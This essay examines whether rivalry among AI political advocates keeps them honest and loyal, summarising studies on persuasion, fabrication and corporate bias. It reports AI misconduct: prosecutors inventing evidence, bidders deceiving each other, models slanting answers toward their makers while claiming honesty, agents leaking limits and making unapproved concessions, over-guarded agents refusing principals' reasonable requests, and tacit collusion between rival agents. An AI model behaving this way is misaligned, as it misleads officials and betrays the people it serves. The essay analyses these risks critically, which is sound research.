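Suppose the utility's lobbyist could win $300,000 of extra business by telling the chair of the energy committee a false story about power cuts. The chair's trust brings the lobbyist $100,000 a year and should last another ten years, so losing it would cost $1 million. If the charity has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the story, the expected cost of lying is $500,000, which is more than the lobbyist would gain. Lying would be profitable if the chance were only 20 per cent, because the expected cost would then be $200,000.

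Research on lobbying supports the idea that access is worth protecting. Washington lobbyists interviewed by Lester Milbrath for a 1963 book described a legislator's trust as essential to their work. In *Gaining Access* (1991), a history of the American farm lobby, John Mark Hansen argued that legislators listen closely to a group when the group serves them better than its rivals do and when they expect the same issues to come up again. A lobbyist who expects to deal with the same legislators again has a reason to be accurate. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office.

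These studies show that access is valuable and that lobbyists say they guard it, but they don't show that lobbyists tell the truth. The incentive to be honest also applies mainly to officials the lobbyist will meet again, so a lobbyist may be much less careful in a leaflet than with a committee chair.

### Does an AI advocate have a reputation?

An AI advocate has no career to protect. If a committee blocks a utility's advocate, the utility can start another one for a few dollars. The utility still risks its own reputation if the advocate writes in its name, so replacing lobbyists with software doesn't remove the whole penalty for lying. But it does remove the check that comes from a lobbyist's need to keep the committee's trust. A human lobbyist with twenty clients may refuse to repeat one client's false figure, because losing the committee chair's trust would also hurt the other nineteen.

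The company that supplies the model could provide a similar check, since its reputation depends on many users. Costello and colleagues gave four leading models permission to invent evidence for conspiracy theories. About 89 per cent of the claims made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro were false, compared with 82 per cent for xAI's Grok 4, 41 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and under 4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory. An official who could verify that an advocate ran on a model that refuses to lie would have some reason to believe the advocate, but a principal who wanted to lie would pick a different model.

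Voters are less able than officials to keep track of who has misled them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five factual or reasoning questions in turn with an adviser. Some AI advisers always argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, and some always argued for the wrong one. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed advisers with a good record 67 per cent of the time and those with a bad record 21 per cent. Without that feedback, advisers that had always been wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and those that had always been right 38 per cent.

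People also trusted the AI at first and became warier only when they saw it make mistakes. Advisers that had been right in the first four conversations were still persuasive when they argued for a falsehood in the fifth. An AI advocate could likewise earn a tenant's trust with accurate answers about stove prices and then mislead the tenant about the bill.

A political opponent can't fully replace the feedback in these experiments. Jones and colleagues showed participants the correct answer. The charity can only tell the tenant that the utility is wrong, so the tenant still has to decide which of them to believe.

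### More persuasive and less accurate

Even an advocate that nobody has told to lie may become less accurate as it becomes more persuasive. The largest study of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers then used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

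The researchers found that training a model for persuasion could matter more than making it larger. Using ten times as much computing power to build a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect on opinion, and tailoring messages to the individual added less than half a point on average. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind, added more. When it chose the best of at least 12 possible replies each time, a small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

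Instructions to provide plenty of facts and evidence were the most effective of eight strategies, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be persuasive. Moral appeals tailored to the listener's values did worse than that basic instruction.

The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81 per cent rated more true than false. But changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

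The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. They were therefore about 70 per cent more persuasive than average, but made between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of roughly one.

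The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims also gave no detectable persuasive advantage once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

This suggests that an accurate advocate can be as persuasive as an inaccurate one that makes as many claims, which is good for the charity. But an advocate that is willing to lie can always make more claims. If there are only eight good arguments against the stove bill, the utility's advocate can invent another 14 to reach 22, and the charity then has to find and answer the 14 false claims. The experiments can't show whether it would manage this, because none of the participants heard from an opponent.

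### Training on simulated votes

Campaigns could make the problem worse by training their models on whatever wins votes. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The title alludes to an essay in which the god Moloch symbolizes competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

In the election task, a model read the biography of a real congressional candidate and wrote two short campaign speeches. Its instructions were to be as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. Twenty voters simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini read both speeches, wrote down their thoughts and voted. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning speeches. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the voters' thoughts, so that it could learn which parts of a speech had worked. Finally, each trained model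 competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new candidates.

In their summary, El and Zou pair a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share, which comes from Llama, with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, which both come from Qwen. The table groups the results by model.

| Model and training | Share of contests won against untrained version | Speeches with disinformation, before and after | Speeches with populist language, before and after |
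|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning speeches | 52.4% | 5.7% / 7.0% | 26.7% / 30.0% |
| Qwen, speeches and thoughts | 53.0% | 5.7% / 7.2% | 26.7% / 29.9% |
| Llama, winning speeches | 54.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% | 23.0% / 24.5% |
| Llama, speeches and thoughts | 54.9% | 5.1% / 6.4% | 23.0% / 25.0% |

The 22.3 per cent increase is from 5.7 to 7.0 per cent of speeches, or from about 58 to 71 out of 1,024. If the two sets of speeches are treated as independent samples, a difference of 13 could easily be due to chance. The rise in disinformation in all four comparisons is somewhat more convincing, although each pair shares the same starting point.

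The measure of disinformation is also narrow. GPT-4o checked whether a speech contained any number or quantitative claim that was missing from the biography. A true figure from elsewhere would count as disinformation, while a false story about power cuts would not if it contained no numbers. The measure shows whether a model ignored its instruction to stick to the source, but not whether voters would have been deceived.

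The choice of simulated voters is another reason to doubt the finding on disinformation. Their personalities came from a set of character sketches that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced these with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, the trained models won by more than before, but election disinformation did not increase on average. The finding on populist language is more robust, because such language still increased with the new profiles, by 19 per cent on average.

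Results in the other two tasks also varied. Under the second training method, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for Llama. Misleading sales pitches became more common for both models but stayed under 3 per cent of the total. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices. Training on a simulated audience can therefore produce text that real people like, at least in sales.

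The most important limitation for premise 4 is that nobody in the election task could expose a lie. The competing speeches were about the same candidate, neither could answer the other, and the voters could not check a figure or remember who had misled them. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can use outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. Their experiment is a fair model of two campaigns competing for approval in private messages, but not of a debate.

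### A prosecutor without a defence lawyer

No one seems to have directly replicated the election result, but Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with a better measure in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. An AI prosecutor had to persuade an AI juror to convict using a fixed list of evidence, so any other evidence it cited was invented.

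Wei and colleagues rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. When the juror began 10 per cent confident of guilt, a small Qwen model playing the prosecutor raised that confidence by 49 points before training and 86 points afterwards. It also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. The prosecutor invented evidence more often when the juror was stubborn. This is a problem for adversarial pluralism, because a charity that makes senators sceptical could give the utility's advocate more reason to invent evidence.

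Penalising misleading tactics during training cut their use by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness improved much less. Teaching the models to recognise made-up claims barely changed how often they produced them. Training for persuasion had also made the models worse at spotting their own made-up claims, so some may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies. The threat of exposure can't deter errors that an advocate doesn't detect, although it can give the principal a reason to check its work.

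In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two AI bidders competed for a contract and could question each other. Each had a private description of its own abilities and costs. Even without permission to lie, at least one bidder used deception in 80 to 92 per cent of sessions, depending on which models competed. When bidders could revise their strategies after a contest, deception tended to increase.

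It is fairly clear that cross-examination failed here because neither the client nor the rival could see the private descriptions. A bidder could therefore point out a contradiction but couldn't prove that a claim was false. The charity has the same problem with the utility's private records of leaks.

### Misleading people with true facts

An advocate can also mislead without saying anything false. In 2024, researchers found that a language model playing a corporate lobbyist could hide who would benefit from an amendment.

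Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured how a goal changes the way a model presents facts. They gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, including some on public policy, each with three favourable facts and three unfavourable ones. Each model wrote one neutral summary and another for an institution that wanted, for example, more people to enrol in a scheme. The second summary almost never left out more of the unfavourable facts, but it tended to put the favourable ones first and describe them more warmly. A cost of up to $8,900 might become "just $8,900". The study measured the text rather than its effect on readers, so this slant may or may not change many decisions.

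Costello and colleagues provide evidence that selected true claims can persuade people of a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o with its ordinary safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory and argued against it. The remaining effect is worrying because most of the claims behind it were true.

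Opponents can correct a false claim more easily than a misleading selection of facts. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points after the false claims and fell by 19.2 after the corrections. But the researchers also told people that the AI system had misled them, and the charity could hardly expect the utility to admit that.

Suppose instead that the utility truthfully tells the tenant that power cuts doubled in a town that banned gas stoves, but leaves out the storm that caused them. A fact-checker would find no error. The charity can respond by mentioning the storm only if it knows about it and can reach the same tenant. It can do even less when the utility puts a favourable fact first or describes a cost as "just" so many dollars. According to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the way an argument is presented can influence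 judges even when the other side can respond.

Lying also carries a greater penalty than misleading people with selected facts. A senator can refuse to see a lobbyist who gave a false figure, but has less reason to do so when every sentence was true. If competition punished only lies, advocates might therefore slant the truth instead. That would fall well short of honesty, but it would be an improvement, since advocates who can't invent evidence can't support every conclusion.

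### When rivalry rewards accuracy

For exposure to work, the charity must discover that a claim is false or misleading, get its answer to the claim's audience before they decide, and persuade them to believe it. Suppose the charity has an 80 per cent chance of spotting a false claim in the utility's texts to voters, its answer reaches a quarter of the recipients, and half of those believe it. On average, the charity would correct the claim for one recipient in ten. At a public hearing, where everyone hears the answer, the figure would be four in ten.

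The principal must also lose something when its advocate's dishonesty is exposed. At the hearing, the utility testifies under its own name and will need the same committee again next year. A senator can ask for the records behind a figure, so the charity's answer carries more weight than a bare denial. Under these conditions, cheap AI should help keep advocates honest, because the charity could check every claim in a long submission overnight, and a false one could hurt the utility far more than it helped.

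Few of these conditions hold for private conversations with voters. The utility may never contact the same tenant again, and the charity can't answer a message it hasn't seen. The charity might hear about a false claim if voters repeated it in public, but they may not. Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post before and after talking to an AI system. Conversations that argued against a conspiracy theory cut the share who would publicly support it by 24 percentage points. Conversations that promoted one had much less effect on what people would post, even when they changed people's beliefs. This reluctance to repeat doubtful claims limits how far a lie spreads but also makes it harder for a rival to find.

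## Are AI advocates loyal to their principals and independent of their rivals?

Premise 5 is that advocates are loyal to their principals and independent of their rivals. The charity can expose the utility's false claims only if the two are really rivals, and exposing them helps the tenant only if someone is arguing for what the tenant wants.

Economists call the difficulty of getting loyal service from an agent the principal-agent problem. Someone who hands work to an agent usually knows less about it than the agent does, can't watch all of it, and may want something the agent doesn't. A tenant who loses a dispute with a landlord can't easily tell whether the case was weak or the lawyer was lazy. People limit the problem by paying for results, imposing professional duties on agents and firing those who let them down.

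An AI advocate can still fail the tenant by misreading the tenant's wishes, favouring its supplier, or arguing less well for the tenant than it would have for the other side. It doesn't pad its hours, but a bonus won't make it more loyal, and its behaviour depends heavily on training that its supplier controlled.

### Guessing what a principal wants

In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine software that learns a person's political views from their past votes and conversations. The simplest version would advise its owner on how to vote. More speculatively, it would cast the vote itself, or join a huge legislature where millions of proxies debate and pass laws. They argue that politicians learn very little from elections because each voter picks one bundle of positions and the winner guesses the rest, whereas a proxy could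 answer hundreds of detailed questions a year.

The proxy would act alone when its owner's record made their position clear, and otherwise ask them. It could also guess the owner's answer and then check it with them. The results would help the proxy learn how often it needs to ask and help the owner judge how far to trust it. Checking would take up some of the time the proxy was meant to save.

Like critics of the silent proxy, Schneier and Sanders worry that people who leave politics to software may never work out their own views. They add that an owner might come to believe the proxy's version of what the owner thinks. The owner would then approve the proxy's mistakes, so checking would no longer catch them.

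Gudiño-Rosero's dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), measured how accurately language models guess a person's policy choices. It calls the models digital twins because they are adjusted to stand in for particular people. In the data, 267 people in Brazil made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The best of six models matched the person's choice 76.7 per cent of the time, and three others did so about 70 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time.

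These twins were based on less information about their owners than the name suggests. The models learned from half of the participants and then predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation, so they were predicting what someone like the tenant would want. They still usually did better than a rule that assumed people always prefer their own side's policies. But an advocate with 77 per cent accuracy, choosing between two versions of each bill, would pick the wrong version for about 23 bills in 100.

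All six models were also less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education than for people with one. If AI advocates had the same weakness, they would do the worst job for some of the people with the least political influence.

The models were more useful for describing the whole group. The choices of a random 5 per cent of participants accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the policies were with everyone. Adding a model's predictions for more people raised this to about 75 per cent. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, so a senator can learn what tenants think overall even if some tenants' letters support the wrong amendment.

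The experiment first appeared in 2024 and used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A current model that could interview the tenant would probably do better. Gudiño-Rosero also found that hostile text can make AI systems misreport people's views, so an advocate that reads its opponents' messages needs some protection against such text.

### Being represented or taking part

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tried the interview approach with 746 Americans. Each participant helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, using three different methods on three different topics. In one method, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played invented people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the simplest,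 a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without a discussion.

People were most satisfied when they took part themselves, with an average score of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 when they had an agent and 6.1 when they dealt with a single AI system. On a separate satisfaction questionnaire, having an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single system and taking part. For perceived fairness it closed 82 per cent, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

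Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and another said they had no agency in the discussion despite the interview. People who took part directly changed their preferred budgets slightly more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 for those with an agent. This is weak support for the worry that people learn less from a discussion when a proxy argues for them. No participants talked to other humans, so the experiment didn't test whether people would prefer that to having an agent. When asked to imagine the choice, they split evenly.

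A loyal agent may also be bad for the discussion. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence on the final budget. Human participants with less cooperative agents were more inclined to prefer having an agent over taking part themselves. If the tenant, the utility and the charity all gave such instructions, none would gain an advantage and the senator would have more to read.

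The agent's model also mattered. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that a principal might not notice such a difference. Anthropic had AI agents trade the belongings of 69 employees in an office marketplace. In two of four parallel versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

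For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A tenant could be just as content with an advocate that keeps losing arguments a better one would have won, and political outcomes have no sale prices to compare.

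### Agents that work for their supplier

An advocate may understand the tenant perfectly and still serve someone else. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer does, from a go-between, who deals with both sides as a matchmaker does. They define a platform agent as an AI go-between that its supplier controls and designs to serve the supplier's interests. Such an agent might favour the supplier's own products, or keep its user's attention on whatever earns the supplier the most money.

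Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to be the default. Technology companies already have the users and the data, need to earn back what they have spent on AI, and can buy smaller competitors. Users would also find it hard to leave. After years of working with the tenant, an assistant would have details of the asthma, the lease and the family budget that a replacement would have to collect from scratch.

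Their alternative is the "agent advocate", which the user controls and which acts only for that user. It could run on the user's computer or in an encrypted private cloud. They want governments to fund computing power and AI models that no platform owns, and to stop platforms from blocking outside agents. They also propose credentials to certify that an agent has a duty of loyalty to its user. Two political opponents with such agents could deal with each other without depending on a company that serves both.

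The most practical objection is that people like convenience. Hundreds of millions already use platform companies' chatbots although alternatives exist. A firm that sells loyal agents could also change its business model once it had enough customers. Kapoor and colleagues concede that ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved". Giving the tenant control removes one reason for disloyalty, but the tenant's agent could still misunderstand instructions or be biased by its training.

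There is now good evidence that some models have such a slant. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They compared how each company's models treated its own scandals with how those models treated other companies' scandals, and with how other models treated the same stories. On their scale, a score of 1 would mean a model was always entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the others.

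| Company | Average favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | No significant favouritism |

Asked about regulation after reading an article on OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, a DeepSeek model answered that this was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more. Finke and Casper picked that answer as an extreme example. Most of the slant is too small to notice in a single reply, and they can't tell whether companies intended it. It could, for instance, be a side effect of training on employees' writing. DeepSeek is a leading supplier of models that anyone can download, so running a model at home doesn't guarantee that it's free of its maker's influence.

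At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least. This may mean that the problem is going away, or that newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (*Value Leakage*, 2026) found a similar slant in advice. They asked models how likely the AI boom was to end in a crash, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected their estimates. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

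Betley and colleagues also found that models' moral preferences could distort factual estimates. Most models tended to give higher estimates of the number of spots on all the world's giraffes when a high estimate would send a donation to a good cause. Claude models often claimed to be giving their honest best estimate while they adjusted it. An advocate running on a model that prefers clean air might similarly underestimate the cost of electric stoves. That would mislead both the senator and the charity, which would be planning its campaign around the wrong figure.

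### Arguing one side better than the other

If a model favours one side of an issue, the utility and the charity might get advocates of different quality from the same supplier at the same price. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with four models and 145 questions of opinion, most of them moral dilemmas. They first asked each model for its position several times, in different words, and discarded questions on which any model was inconsistent. The models then debated each other, sometimes arguing for the position they had given and sometimes against it, and another AI model picked the winner.

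All four models won more often when they argued for the position they had said they held. But when a different AI judge compared individual arguments without knowing which positions the models held, it preferred the arguments that models had made against their own positions. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence.

One possible explanation is that the judge in the debates already agreed with the debaters. When both sides presented their arguments at once, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever debater argued for it. AI models tend to have similar views on moral questions, so a debater defending its own position may often have been defending the judge's too. Carro and colleagues used no human judges, so their results don't show that the utility would get a worse advocate before a human senator,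 but they do suggest a danger if the senator's office uses an AI system to summarise the two sides.

When they could choose a side, the models also often switched to the judge's position if they learned that the judge was likely to disagree with their own. A standing agent with vague instructions might likewise present a senator with only the parts of the tenant's case that the senator already liked.

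### Rivals that cooperate

Even a loyal advocate gives the public little protection if it goes easy on its opponents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail.

- Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two health charities' agents send a committee incompatible amendments.
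- Conflict happens when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. The utility and the charity might both prefer a later deadline with a subsidy, for example, but keep fighting over the original bill.
- Collusion is cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete, usually in secret and at someone else's expense.

Collusion is the main threat to independence. Agents can collude explicitly, by communicating, or tacitly, without communicating. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. It found that the algorithms raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. The software had apparently learned to keep prices high instead of undercutting the competitor.

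Political agents could learn something similar. Suppose the utility's and the charity's standing agents meet on bill after bill, and each finds that attacking the other's figures brings an attack on its own. Both might stop checking each other's figures without ever agreeing to, so an investigator who searched their messages wouldn't find an agreement. Their principals could benefit from facing less criticism, but the senator would lose the scrutiny that premise 4 relies on.

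Two copies of one model might collude more easily. Hammond and colleagues describe a line of reasoning, popular with some decision theorists, in which an agent assumes that a sufficiently similar opponent will make the same choice as it does, so it cooperates and expects the opponent to do the same. Project Deal is some evidence against this happening by default. Claude models represented both buyers and sellers, and the stronger ones still took advantage of the weaker. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. But the market lasted only a week, so the agents had little chance to learn that bargaining less hard with each other might benefit them.

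### One model on both sides

Rival advocates that use the same model can fail the senator without colluding, because they may overlook the same things. Suppose many older flats need new wiring before they can take an electric stove, and the model lacks this information. The utility's advocate can't tell the senator, though doing so would help the utility, and the charity's advocate can't prepare an answer or suggest a grant for rewiring. Giving the two advocates opposite instructions changes what they argue for but doesn't supply the missing fact.

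The best measurements of this overlap come from forecasting. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that errors by copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that the copies always failed together. If the correlation is ρ, then N forecasters are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies are therefore worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and two copies about 1.2.

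If two advocates each had a 20 per cent chance of missing an important fact, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 4 per cent of the time. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.68, both would miss it about 15 per cent of the time. Real advocates' mistakes might overlap less than forecasters' do, because the utility and the charity can give their advocates different documents.

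Using different suppliers helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Three separate companies can therefore produce models that are wrong about the same things, perhaps because they train on much of the same text. These correlations don't show that models from different companies are more alike than copies of one model, because the two studies measured errors differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so a group of models is less diverse than the number of providers suggests.

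Shared failures can also affect the same people repeatedly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research on whether separate systems built from the same components all reject the same individuals. If one advocate misreads a tenant with unusual views, switching to another company's advocate might therefore not help.

### Concessions that nobody approved

Most chatbots learn to help whoever they are talking to. An advocate spends much of its time talking to its principal's opponents, so this habit can make it disloyal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car. The buyer asks for the lowest price the seller would take, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then offers less and threatens to leave, and the agent accepts, adding that the seller seems keen to get the sale over with.

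Suppose the tenant's advocate may accept a rent increase of up to $10 a month in return for a new stove. It must ask the tenant before agreeing to anything between $10 and $20, and must never go above $20. The landlords' agent offers to stop opposing the bill if it allows an increase of $18. The tenant's advocate agrees without asking the tenant, who might have said yes, and tells the senator that tenants support the compromise.

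*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 downloadable models on negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and rent deposits. The test drew on the legal duties of human agents, including loyalty, keeping secrets and staying within their authority. The models broke at least one of these duties in 48 per cent of the agreements they reached. Each model made an agreement or released a protected document without the required approval in between 2 and 23 per cent of its negotiations.

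A simple negotiating program written for Liu's test captured on average 70 per cent of the possible gain. When Liu added one sentence that revealed the principal's limit to the opponent, the gain fell to zero, because the opponent offered exactly that amount and refused to change its offer. Similarly, if the landlords' agent learned that the tenant would accept $20, it would have no reason to offer $18. Liu designed the opponent to be harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit what they learn.

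The program met all of its duties and reached the right outcome in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 6 to 75 per cent for the models, so the task was possible. Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The leading commercial models might do better, but they also make such mistakes. According to *Loyal Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease requirements while negotiating a rental.

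Stricter instructions can cause the opposite problem, making an advocate too guarded with its own principal. Li and Shi tested 13 models and found that three often refused reasonable requests from their own principals, such as to summarize the principal's notes. An advocate that won't tell the tenant what it has offered the landlords is about as disloyal as one that offers too much. Li and Shi tried two remedies, and each reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other.

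Negotiating legislation would probably be harder for AI advocates than negotiating refunds. Software can check whether $18 is more than $10, but a dispute over legislation may be about a clause that lets landlords recover "reasonable costs". An advocate could accept that wording in good faith without recognising it as a concession. The safest arrangement is to let advocates explore deals but require the principal's approval before they commit to one. This would slow bargaining down, and it would not settle who has to approve in a large organisation.

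### A bill that regulates the advocates' supplier

Suppose the legislature is debating a bill that would make AI companies liable for harm their models cause and let outside inspectors test those models. A consumer group supports the bill, and an association of small software firms opposes it. Both use AI advocates that run on a model from a company the bill would regulate.

If that model plays down its maker's failures, it will weaken the consumer group's case and strengthen the association's. Suppose each side's case would normally move a wavering senator 10 points on a 100-point scale, in opposite directions. If the slant takes two points from the consumer group's case and adds two to the association's, the senator ends up four points further from supporting the bill. Neither advocate has an opposite slant to correct this, so the convex hull condition for learning from biased advisers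 may fail even though the two sides disagree about everything else.

Clear instructions might remove the slant. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's coding agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as a Claude model's, but stopped when told to be fair. OpenAI's coding agent remained biased after the same instruction. Finke and Casper asked models to discuss news stories, not to campaign for a law, and three companies' models showed no favouritism. It may also be unclear which result the company wants. A large AI company might welcome rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, in which case a slant in its favour would help the consumer group.

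Researchers could test this by asking models from several companies to argue for the bill, then changing only the name of the company it would affect most. If a model's arguments became weaker whenever the bill threatened its maker, that would be evidence of disloyalty. The consumer group couldn't do this with a handful of letters, because Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to measure slants of a few per cent. A university or watchdog could do it once and publish the results.

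The shared supplier creates other risks even if the model has no slant. The consumer group's strategy, including the amendments it would secretly accept, may pass through the servers of a company with a stake in the bill. A contract can forbid the company to read the strategy, but the group would struggle to verify that the company had complied. The company can also change the model's standing instructions during the campaign. Finke and Casper cite a statement by xAI's head of engineering that a change to Grok's instructions had told it to reject sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A similar change here would affect both advocates at once, so neither side could use its own advocate to discover it.

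The consumer group could avoid the secrecy problem by running a downloadable model on its own computers, and could reduce the risk of slant by comparing drafts from several companies' models. But if a bill covered every major AI company, the group might have no clearly disinterested supplier. It would then need someone who knows the industry's record to decide which failures to raise and check that the final draft still includes them.

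## Invented supporters and overloaded officials

Premise 6 is that advocates speak for real people and officials can take in what they say. It can fail if a campaign invents its supporters or if real people send more than an office can read. These problems are hard to fix together because an office that makes it easy to write in will hear from more real tenants but will also be easier to fool.

### False comments before chatbots

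Computational propaganda is the use of automated accounts and content to manipulate public opinion. Astroturfing means presenting a paid campaign as spontaneous public support. They often occur together, but a lobbying firm can astroturf with a hired crowd, and a government can use automated accounts to spread rumours without inventing any supporters.

The largest known American case of invented public support predates chatbots. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission sought public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Several broadband companies hired firms that submitted more than 8 million comments, about a third of the total, according to Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice and comment process*. Many used the names of real people, including some who had died.

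Competition didn't stop either side from submitting false comments. New York's attorney general later found that one college student had submitted 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under made-up names. The two sets of false comments were nearly equal in size, but nobody could learn what Americans thought by counting all the comments.

Brookings notes that Congress left it unclear whether agencies should treat comments as a measure of public opinion or only search them for useful information. If an agency only wants information, 8 million copies of one argument are worth no more than one copy, and there is little point in faking them. Elected officials are more likely to count the messages they receive, because the writers may also be voters.

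Copied comments used to be fairly easy to spot. By 2020, a researcher named Weiss had submitted machine-written comments to a federal website and concluded that people couldn't tell them from other comments, according to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020). A Senate committee that looked at 14 agencies found many of the same weaknesses.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

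The best-documented recent case closely resembles the stove bill. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules on furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set sales targets for electric models, rising from 30 per cent in 2027 to 90 per cent by 2036, and charged fees on gas models, though people could still have bought them. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

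Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda attract only a handful of comments. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

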